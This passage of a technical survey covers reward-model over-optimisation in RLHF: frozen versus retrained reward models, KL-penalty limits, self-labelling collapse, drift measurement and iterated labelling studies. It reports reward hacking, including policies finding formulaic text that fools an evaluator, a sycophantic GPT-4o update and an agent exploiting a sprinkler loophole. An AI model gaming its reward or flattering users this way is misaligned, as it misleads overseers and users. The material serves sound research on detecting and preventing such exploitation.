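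These experiments support updating a reward model with new labels. Freezing the model stopped both the updates and the new labels, so the experiments can't show whether updates without new labels would have helped. The labels in the frozen-model test also came from the game's true score, which makes them more consistent than human judgements.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) drew the general conclusion that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models, and that further feedback is needed to correct the loopholes they find. They proposed training the reward model in parallel with the agent while a user keeps giving feedback, and called such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

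Later language-model projects still froze the reward model within each run. One probable reason is that a language model starts from a competent supervised policy, whose outputs already resemble the labelled ones, while an Atari agent may start from random play.

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate what retraining between runs could be worth. If a distance d is divided into k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

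k · (d/k) · ( α − β log(d/k) ) = d ( α − β log d + β log k ).

Retraining therefore adds β d log k, provided that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances are additive. It does not reduce the shortfall from ordinary noise, which is part of α. The benefit can also be brief. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates restored a reward model's agreement with an expert model's numerical scores, but after each update the policy over-optimised the new version within 200 steps.

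### Frozen rewards for agents, robots and a chatbot

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The reward came from a process reward model, which scores each action and not just the finished attempt. Choudhury fitted this model to 10,000 attempts by the current policy to predict how likely an action was to lead to success. A value function makes a similar prediction, but here the policy was trained to maximise the reward model's output, so the reward model's errors became part of the policy's goal.

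With this reward model frozen, the score it gave the policy on validation tasks rose throughout training. The policy's success rate reached 82% but began to fall after 400 steps, eventually to 70%. Several reward models trained on different parts of the data also gave rising scores, so comparing them did not reveal the decline. In the main experiments, Choudhury retrained the reward model on the latest policy's attempts between rounds, and success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Each retraining used real game outcomes, which added information from outside the loop.

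In robotics, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, describe a failure that nobody would notice by watching for a drop in success. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera images against the instruction. At the start the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs:

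| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with images re-rendered | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The formula for the optimal policy explains why success and failure rose together. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average for all attempts was 0.32 because most achieved very little. Training replaced these low-scoring attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so the failures could become more common without scoring higher than successes.

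A standard accuracy test would have missed it too. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict, before training, which of three block-stacking arrangements Robometer would get wrong. After training, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials after Robometer training.

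The last row of the table shows that a frozen reward model's error can be corrected without retraining. After each attempt, the team reset every object not named in the instruction to its original position in the simulator, rendered new images and used Robometer to score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. This correction requires a simulator and knowledge of which error to remove.

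Over-optimisation has also affected a publicly released model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert summarises in *Lecture 9*, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the main rewards during training. Benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

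Lambert also describes a check that takes fewer resources, which Anthropic used in 2022. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised the policy against only one. When that model's score kept rising after the other's had stopped, the policy was probably exploiting errors specific to the first model. This check misses errors that both models share, such as those caused by labeller bias.

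### What the KL penalty prevents

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main way to control over-optimisation in practice. It penalises the policy for favouring outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in ten adds about 1.1 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this is only about 0.05 points of reward, so the change raises the policy's objective if the output, now sampled one time in ten, scores about 0.6 points more than the alternatives. The penalty stops the policy from producing very unusual text for tiny gains in score, but it won't stop the policy from exploiting a moderately large error in the reward model.

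In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not change the gold score at any given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues also attribute their plateau to the penalty. In single runs, the gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations at β = 0.001, and by at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05.

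Failures that the reference policy already produces fairly often can become more common with only a small increase in KL distance from that policy. Raising the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25% can take as little as 0.04 nats. Luo and colleagues found that these failures increased with KL distance at every checkpoint, so gentler optimisation would only have slowed the increase. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning run in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, with the logged KL staying below 0.01. But training software often logs KL per token, so the figure for a whole answer may have been much larger.

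The KL penalty can also fail if the reward model makes extremely large errors often enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its score by any amount with almost no KL divergence while its true quality stays the same. Suppose scores above a million occur with probability one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score and about 0.00015 nats of KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−1,000,000) of a score above a million, raising it to one in 100,000 would add 10 nats.

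The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found no text with enough reward to offset its KL penalty. They also prove that loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit when the errors are light-tailed. However, the proof requires the errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice.

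KL divergence compares probabilities without regard to quality, so the penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones. In the example with outputs A, B and C, no value of β raises the average true quality above about 0.86. If training the reward model on a few new comparisons made it score C below A, the policy could move almost entirely to A and reach 0.9.

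## Why does a reward model drift when it is trained alongside the policy?

In the example with outputs A, B and C, a few new human comparisons would have corrected the reward model. But joint training also changes the reward model's weights in ways unrelated to human judgement, and some of those changes make its scores worse. Several mechanisms can cause this, and more than one can occur in the same run.

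### When both networks maximise the same score

Suppose one optimiser adjusts both networks to maximise the policy's objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty.

If the reward model adds 1 to every score, the objective rises by 1, because the KL term depends only on the policy's probabilities and doesn't change. The reward model can repeat this at every step, so the objective has no maximum. The policy learns nothing from the rise, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't favour any output.

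Holding the average score fixed prevents this, but the reward model can still widen the gaps between outputs. The reference policy wrote output C 2% of the time, so a policy that writes only C has a KL divergence from it of log 50, or about 3.9 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this is about 0.2 points. Once C scores more than 0.2 points above the reference policy's average, a policy that writes only C beats an untrained one, and the reward model can keep raising C's score without increasing the penalty. This can happen with any output that the reference policy can produce, because the KL penalty for writing only that output is finite and the score has no upper limit.

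Fitting the reward model to human comparisons avoids the problem because it gives the reward model a different objective from the policy's. The problem returns when the score depends on the policy's own behaviour. In majority voting, for example, the policy answers a question many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches the label earns a reward of 1.

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 35% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer nearly always wins the majority vote. Training on that vote then raises the average reward from 0.40 toward 1 while accuracy falls from 35% toward zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that the probability of the leading answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Majority voting can therefore improve accuracy at first, on problems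 where the correct answer already leads.

Longer training can go wrong even on those. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the self-assigned reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. The KL penalty rose sharply at the same time but didn't prevent the collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 846 steps on science questions correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed, so they all received the full reward.

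One response is to give the policy a bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that in GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a fixed bonus prevents collapse if it is added before the division but not after. As disagreement becomes rare, the standard deviation shrinks, so the division magnifies the reward for agreeing but not a bonus added later. In either position, the bonus can at most keep the answers varied, because it contains no information about which one is right.

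A small amount of ground truth can stop a policy from exploiting its evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. In a long self-evaluation run, accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found formulaic text that made the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10% of prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

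### Training on its own verdicts

A separate reward model can harden its own errors in a similar way. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the reward model scores B higher by a margin of 0.1. It therefore gives B a σ(0.1), or 52%, chance of winning. Now let it label the pair itself, record B as the winner, and take a step of size 1 on the usual logistic loss. Treating the margin m as the only thing that changes, the step is

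m → m + 1 − σ(m).

If people label the pair instead, B wins 40% of the time, and the average step is m + 0.4 − σ(m). The table compares the two.

| Steps taken | Confidence in B, own hard labels | Confidence in B, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 64% | 49% |
| 2 | 72% | 47% |
| 3 | 77% | 45% |

Training on human labels moves the reward model's confidence in B towards 40%, the correct value, but training on its own labels moves it towards 100%. Every later label it generates will also favour B. The final confidence would be wrong even if the initial ranking were right. If people preferred B 60% of the time, the model's confidence would pass 60% on the first step and keep rising.

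The reward model could instead be trained on its own predicted probability, 52%, as a soft label. The expected margin after an update is then m + σ(m) − σ(m) = m, so the margin does not change and the model learns nothing. If the winner is sampled with that probability instead, each update moves the margin up or down at random, but the expected change is still zero.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* tested hard self-labels on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In one baseline, the reward model took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trained on the pair as if a person had ranked them. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 76.0% before training and 76.0% or 76.1% afterwards, depending on the policy. Gains and losses on individual benchmarks offset each other. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points on RM-Bench, which tests for bias toward style, and fell by 1.5 points on JudgeBench,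 which uses difficult real-world answers. According to the paper, the top and bottom answers are sometimes equally good, but the update widens the gap between their scores anyway, so the reward model fits superficial differences.

Another baseline used the group's mean score to separate good answers from bad ones, and average accuracy fell to about 69%. The paper attributes the drop to the lack of a learned estimate of each prompt's expected score. Both baselines force a split between good and bad answers in almost every group, so forced splits alone can't explain why only one collapsed.

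### Forgetting what the current policy no longer shows

Each update corrects the reward model only on the pairs in its batch, but it changes weights that affect every score. Suppose one internal feature responds to both warmth and flattery. Early in training, labellers compare warm answers with rude ones, and the feature gains a positive weight. Later the policy stops being rude and starts to flatter, so new comparisons push the weight down. This lowers the reward for warmth as well as for flattery, and because the batches no longer contain rude answers, no comparison restores the reward for warmth. If the policy then becomes rude again, the reward model may not score its rude answers lower than warm ones.

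*FLoRA* (2025) demonstrates this drift in robotics and calls it catastrophic reward forgetting. The team trained a reward model and a policy to close a drawer, then fine-tuned the reward model on a small set of preferences about how the robot should move. The fine-tuned model gave high reward only in a narrow region of states and actions, and its scores got much worse across a large area outside it. A policy trained on these scores learned to avoid the left side of the drawer, which undermined the original task. The new preferences were real, so forgetting can happen without self-labelling.

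Limited capacity makes the trade-off harder to avoid. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which outputs it has to score. The paper recommends the best fit for the current policy's outputs, because the next policy update will use them. By the same reasoning, that fit will usually be worse than the old one on the old outputs, which does no harm until the policy starts producing them again. Replaying past comparisons, including examples of bad outputs that the policy no longer writes, keeps training the reward model on the old distinctions.

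### Offset and scale

Human comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant c(x) that the reward model adds to all of their scores, so updates can shift it at random. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. But PPO's value function has to learn each shift, and until it does, its errors distort the advantages.

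Repeated human labels do constrain the scale of the rewards. If people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, a reward margin of 0.41 fits the labels best, and doubling it increases the loss. If every label matches the model's ranking, as hard self-labels always do, this constraint disappears and stretching every margin lowers the loss.

A change in the scale of a reward model's scores can harm the policy without changing any rankings, so a test of ranking accuracy would not detect it. The optimal policy depends on r / β, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the example with A, B and C, β = 0.005 left the policy worse than before training. If the reward model's scores grew tenfold during a run, the policy would move towards the same result even with β still at 0.05.

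A common precaution is to normalise the scores. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) shift and rescale them to a running mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This gives the value function a steadier target and lets them keep the same learning rates throughout. They also recompute the rewards of stored experience after each reward update, since the old values came from an earlier version of the model. They note that normalising leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is true in their control tasks, apart from the effect of any bonus for randomness in the learning algorithm, but with a KL penalty the scale affects which policy is optimal.

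### The reward model shapes its own training data

A reward model can get stuck even with accurate labels if the policy determines what people compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a small grid world where an agent should water every tomato. Its hand-written reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where unwatered tomatoes look watered. One method they tested learns a correction to this reward from comparisons between the current policy's attempts.

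The first policy went straight to the sprinkler. The simulated labeller compared two such attempts and preferred the one that passed more tomatoes, so the update raised the reward for the three tomatoes on the way. This made the area around the sprinkler even more attractive, and the next policy went there too. Further comparisons kept correcting the reward in the same part of the grid, and the agent never explored the tomatoes in the top half.

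Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, build this dependence into the objective by stating the problem on two levels, which makes it a bilevel problem. With φ for the reward model's weights, and with the KL penalty used for language models, it reads:

The upper-level problem is to choose φ to maximise G(φ) = E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ], where the policy π_φ generates both outputs, y_w and y_l, and people prefer y_w.

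Lower level: π_φ is the policy that maximises expected r_φ(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The upper level is the ordinary preference loss with its sign reversed. But φ now matters in two ways, because it sets the scores and, through the policy, also determines which outputs people compare. Writing m for the margin between winner and loser, the gradient has two terms:

∇G = E[ ∇ log σ(m) ] + E[ log σ(m) · ∇ log( π_φ(y_w|x) · π_φ(y_l|x) ) ].

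Ordinary alternation collects a batch, treats it as fixed and updates the reward model, so it includes only the first term. The omitted second term describes how changing the reward model would change the policy and therefore the next batch. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues call the effect of ignoring this dependence "distribution drift" in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (2024).

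It is less clear that including the second term keeps the reward model close to human judgement. The quantity log σ(m) measures how well the reward model predicts a label, so the second term favours policies whose outputs are easy to compare. If people agree 95% of the time on one kind of pair and 60% on another, log σ(m) for a perfectly calibrated reward model averages −0.20 on the first kind and −0.67 on the second. An excellent policy will often write two equally good answers, in which case people choose almost at random and the average falls to about −0.69, the worst value a calibrated model can get. The upper level therefore rewards predictable comparisons whether or not the outputs are good.

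The second term is also hard to compute because it requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to φ. The standard formula for that derivative involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the policy. For a billion weights, the matrix has 10^18 entries. Chakraborty and colleagues approximate the best policy by running a limited number of policy updates. Their convergence proof assumes, among other things, that each reward has a unique best policy.

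The tests used simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes to imitate people. The method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods that alternate in the ordinary way. After half a million steps on the door task, the robot trained with this method opened the door, while the robot trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method, was still stuck. These are gains in true reward, so the extra term helped there despite the weakness in the objective. However, all the methods received fresh labels, so the tests don't show whether the extra term would prevent drift without them.

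For language models, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the matrix. They rearrange the formula for the optimal policy so that it gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + constant.

Substituting this into the upper-level problem removes the lower-level one. A single network then serves as both policy and reward model, and both gradient terms can be computed from its log-probabilities alone.

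Ding and colleagues then replace some of the human labels with the network's own soft labels. If training treats those labels as fixed, their expected gradient is zero, as in the example with A and B. But SAIL also accounts for how the labels change with the network. If p is the network's confidence in one of the outputs, the self-labelled part of the objective becomes

p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

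which is largest when p is 0 or 1. Maximising it makes the network more certain of whatever it already prefers, so soft labels now harden errors too, though more slowly at first than hard labels. Only the human labels in the mix push back.

The results partly match this. One variant kept the dataset's outputs and mixed in the network's own preferences between them. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it widened the average margin from 3.32 with ordinary training to 4.30, but lowered the win rate with an AI judge from 39.1% to 36.4%. On a smaller Phi-3 model, both the margin and the win rate rose. Another variant, which also generated new outputs, hardly changed the margin but had much higher win rates, 50.4% on Llama and 46.7% on Phi-3. In tests on a much smaller model, this variant could become unstable when more than 30% of its training data came from the network itself.

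Gaur and colleagues show another way to avoid the matrix. They train two policies, one on the reward alone and one on the reward plus a small multiple of the upper-level objective, and use the difference between them to estimate the missing gradient. Their analysis covers neural networks, but it is theoretical. The number of samples required grows as ε^(−7/2), so halving the error ε takes about 11 times as many samples.

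### Reward models that cannot train a new policy

The frozen-model test by Ibarz and colleagues showed that a reward model can give useful rewards to the policy trained alongside it but misleading rewards to a new one.

McKinney and colleagues trained a policy, the sampler, together with a reward model, using comparisons that a program labelled from the true reward. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a randomly initialised policy, the relearner, and measured how much true reward the relearner earned.

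Their main environment was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Every run used 2,000 comparisons collected over 50 rounds, but the sampler's total training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they produced ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. When the samplers trained for longer, they performed better, but the relearners performed worse.

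McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is the mix of comparisons used to train the reward model. With 1 million steps, the sampler improved slowly, so the comparisons covered poor, middling and good running. With 8 million steps, it quickly became good, and most comparisons were between two stretches of good running. The reward model then had little data on how to get from bad running to good running, which a new policy has to learn first. Discarding old data can't be the cause, because the method stores its comparisons and keeps using them. The old comparisons were just a small share of the total.

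The other experiment used a 20-by-20 grid split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave cells in that room very high scores by accident. Across 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true reward near zero. When the team averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers hardly changed, so looking only at them would have hidden the difference.

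The failure is not universal, since longer sampler training did not hurt the relearners in a simpler grid of 10 by 10 cells. It is also not always drift, since a reward model may fail in the outer room because it was never any good there. McKinney and colleagues tested only the finished reward models, so their results can't show whether updates made a model worse in the outer room or it was bad there from the start.

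Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a similar test with better results. Their method, preference-based reward repair, adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. The loss discourages corrections where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Each pair compares an attempt by the current policy with one by a reference policy. They repaired rewards for controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, then trained new policies from scratch with three random seeds per reward. All three repaired rewards produced near-optimal policies.

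Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than the policies used during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, which shows that a reward model can pass a retraining test at one length of training and fail at another. They therefore advise training new policies for about the same number of steps as during the repair.

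The two studies differ too much to tell why one succeeded and the other mostly didn't. Repair starts from a reward that already covers every situation, if imperfectly, while McKinney and colleagues learned theirs from scratch. The comparisons with a reference policy also kept some variety in the data. Both studies used simulated labels, so real labellers' mistakes could add problems.

### How to measure drift

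The reward curve can't reveal drift, and a policy and reward model that have stabilised together may still have drifted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that they can converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

A direct test for drift is to collect human comparisons that the reward model never trains on, some between early outputs and some between current ones. If accuracy falls on the early pairs, the updates have damaged the model's ability to make distinctions it used to make. A fall on the current pairs is harder to interpret. The policy may now produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, or outputs so similar to each other that people disagree about which is better. Scoring the same current pairs with the original frozen reward model helps separate these effects from drift. If the updated model does worse than the original, the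 updates caused the drop. If both do badly, the cause is probably distribution shift or disagreement among labellers.

Such tests need a lot of labels. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and gradual drift over any one part of a run might be smaller than that. Accuracy also misses changes in confidence. In the self-labelling example, the reward model ranked B above A throughout, so its accuracy on that pair didn't change. But its average loss on human labels rose from 0.70 to 0.99, when giving each response a 50% chance would have scored 0.69. Recording the loss as well as the accuracy would have revealed the problem.

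A fixed public benchmark is a weaker substitute. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, and found that over-training a judge for accuracy on a fixed set may not make it a better reward. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that evaluators should be tested on the outputs that appear during policy training, and especially on how well they distinguish different answers to the same prompt.

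This kind of monitoring takes little effort when a program can check the answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the correctness of all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy produced in each run, using an answer key that was not used to compute the reward. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. If the reward had instead risen further and further above accuracy, that would have been an early sign of exploitation. Errors can cancel out in a steady average, so the paper also checked whether answers with a given predicted probability of being correct were correct that often.

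Training a fresh policy on the updated reward model is a more demanding test, since it can expose errors on outputs the current policy no longer produces. The test should include a second fresh policy trained on the original reward model, and both policies should be judged by people or by another measure that neither reward model influences. *The Flip Side of RLHF* reports this comparison for its main method, which updates the reward model on its own rankings but filters out unclear cases. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

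| Reward used to train the policy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 16.31% | 51.68% |
| Reward model updated during the same run | 17.85% | 53.28% |
| Final updated reward model, fresh policy | 20.20% | 54.24% |

The updated reward model passed, and the fresh policies beat the ones trained alongside it. One likely reason is that the fresh policies trained against the final version from the first step, while the earlier policies spent much of their training on less finished versions. But this test was easier than the one the HalfCheetah relearners faced. A fresh language-model policy starts from the same competent checkpoint as the previous one and will probably write similar outputs during training, so it may never produce the outputs that the reward model has come to score unreliably. Starting from a different base model or training for longer would make the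 test harder.

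## Do fresh preference labels keep the reward model accurate?

The most direct way to keep an updated reward model close to human judgement is to keep collecting human preference labels on the policy's new outputs. Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF. Many use the two names interchangeably, but "online" sometimes means that the updates happen continuously rather than in a few large rounds.

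### One round of the loop

1. The current policy writes two or more outputs for each of a set of prompts.
2. People compare the outputs.
3. The developers refit the reward model, usually to the old and new comparisons together.
4. They train the policy against the refitted model, and its outputs start the next round.

The first step makes this different from simply buying more labels, because labellers see the overrated output more often once the policy exploits the reward model's error. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the reference policy wrote the overrated output C only 2% of the time, so about 39 of 1,000 random pairs from that policy would compare C with a different output. After training at β = 0.01, the policy writes C 23% of the time, and about 354 of 1,000 pairs would make that comparison.

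The effect reverses if the policy favours C too strongly. A policy that wrote C 99% of the time would produce only about 20 such pairs per 1,000, and the other pairs would hardly help the reward model rank C against A. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* points out that ordinary sampling relies entirely on the policy's randomness to produce useful comparisons.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

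Anthropic was an early large-scale user of the loop. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of high-scoring outputs in the training data. About once a week, they asked crowdworkers to compare outputs from their best policy, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies from the combined data. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once.

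To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from early models. The second's learned from the same number of comparisons, a third each from early models, best-of-n sampling and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence for fresh labels because people both gave the labels and judged the results, though it is a single pair of runs and covers only helpfulness.

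The reward model still made errors after this loop. The final version, trained on all the data, predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on outputs from early models, 70% on best-of-n outputs and 67% on outputs from the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that better outputs are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but a reward model that was worse at judging the newest outputs would produce the same figures. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often the labellers agreed with one another on each set. The crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training also didn't match the reward model's predictions, and the team attributes much of the mismatch to distribution shift.

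The question labellers answer also matters. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two replies. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but very little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. At one stage the policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. More such comparisons probably wouldn't have fixed this. The team partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and hoped to have labellers pick the best reply in future.

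In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind tried two rounds of the loop. The first used 55,000 episodes in which people asked an agent to build towers, and the second added new feedback on the trained agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process, not a one-time algorithm. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the data, models and training details behind Claude and Llama 2 are not fully available, which limits what outsiders can learn from the big commercial projects.

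### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tracked over-optimisation from round to round. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human labellers with a gold reward model. Theirs had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million.

In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a new reward model on the comparisons and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. With β = 0.0001, the KL penalty for moving 200 nats from the reference policy was only 0.02 points of reward, so it did little to limit over-optimisation. The team ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

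In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances if the policy restarted from the supervised model each time. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

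The study also compared different answers to three design questions:

| Design question | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model? | All rounds pooled; the latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward model scores the policy? | The latest; several combinations of all the reward models so far | Little difference at 70 million parameters; combinations improved at 160 million |
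| Where does the policy restart? | The supervised model; the previous policy; a point in between | The supervised model was most robust |

By the fourth round, the pooled dataset held about four times as many comparisons as the others, so its advantage may come mostly from its size. Pooling may also protect against forgetting. Fresh labels helped even without the extra data. A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons held up much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number.

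Pooling may also explain part of the levelling-off, since the second round doubles the data, the third increases it by half and the fourth by a third. But the gains shrank for most methods, including some that didn't pool, so there must be other causes. One is that less of the gap between the reward model and the gold model was left to close.

The choice of starting point had the most dramatic failures. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was by then learning from fresh comparisons. Wolf and colleagues put this down to the policy's outputs having become too uniform after so much optimisation. They also tried restarting from a point between the policy's previous starting weights and its final ones:

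new start = (1 − η) · (previous start) + η · (previous policy).

Setting η = 1 continues from the previous policy, and smaller values undo some of the last round's training. Results with this compromise improved steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover runs that had over-optimised badly.

Restarting from the supervised model discards the useful things the policy has learned along with any exploits, so each round can get only as far as one round of training allows. Wolf and colleagues see this as a loss of flexibility.

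These failures also qualify Gao and colleagues' estimate of how much retraining could help. Their formula describes a policy that continues training from where it stopped, and that arrangement performed worst here. This is probably because the formula works best when each stretch of training ends before the policy has over-optimised, and 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty went well past that point.

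An average score can hide disagreements about individual outputs, so the team also compared the distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. Within a round, the two distributions became more alike until the policy's outputs resembled those in the latest comparisons. They then moved apart again, fastest in the first round. Fresh labels thus made the reward model accurate on outputs similar to those the gold model had just compared, but further training could still move the policy away from such outputs.

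### A label for every step

If a reward model is accurate only near its latest labels, an obvious response is to collect labels more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, tests this approach. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the labeller is a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The labeller scores two outputs, converts the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and uses that probability to choose between them at random. It therefore sometimes picks the output it scores lower, as a person might.

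The experiments use 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt, and compare four schedules:

- Offline: the original policy generates all the pairs, the reward model learns from the choices, and the policy then trains against the finished reward model.
- Periodic: every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the team retrains both networks from their initial weights on all the data so far. The new policy then generates the next pairs.
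- Online: both networks update after every batch of 64 choices and never restart.
- Online with exploration: the same, except that the algorithm also chooses which pairs to show the labeller.

Shorter periods are known to work better, but retraining from scratch more often takes more computation. With K equal periods, the first retraining processes 1/K of the data, the second 2/K, and so on up to all of it, for a total of (K + 1)/2 passes through the full dataset. Eight periods therefore take 4.5 times as much training as the offline schedule, and retraining after each of the 3,125 batches would take about 1,563 times as much. The online schedule avoids this by adjusting the existing networks.

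#### The update rules

For each prompt in a batch, the policy writes 16 outputs. In the plain online version, the labeller compares two chosen at random. The reward model then takes one step on the usual preference loss.

The policy trains on pairs of outputs. For an output y compared with another output y′, its update is

( p(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε ) · ∇ log π(y|x) − β · ∇KL( π_avg ‖ π ),

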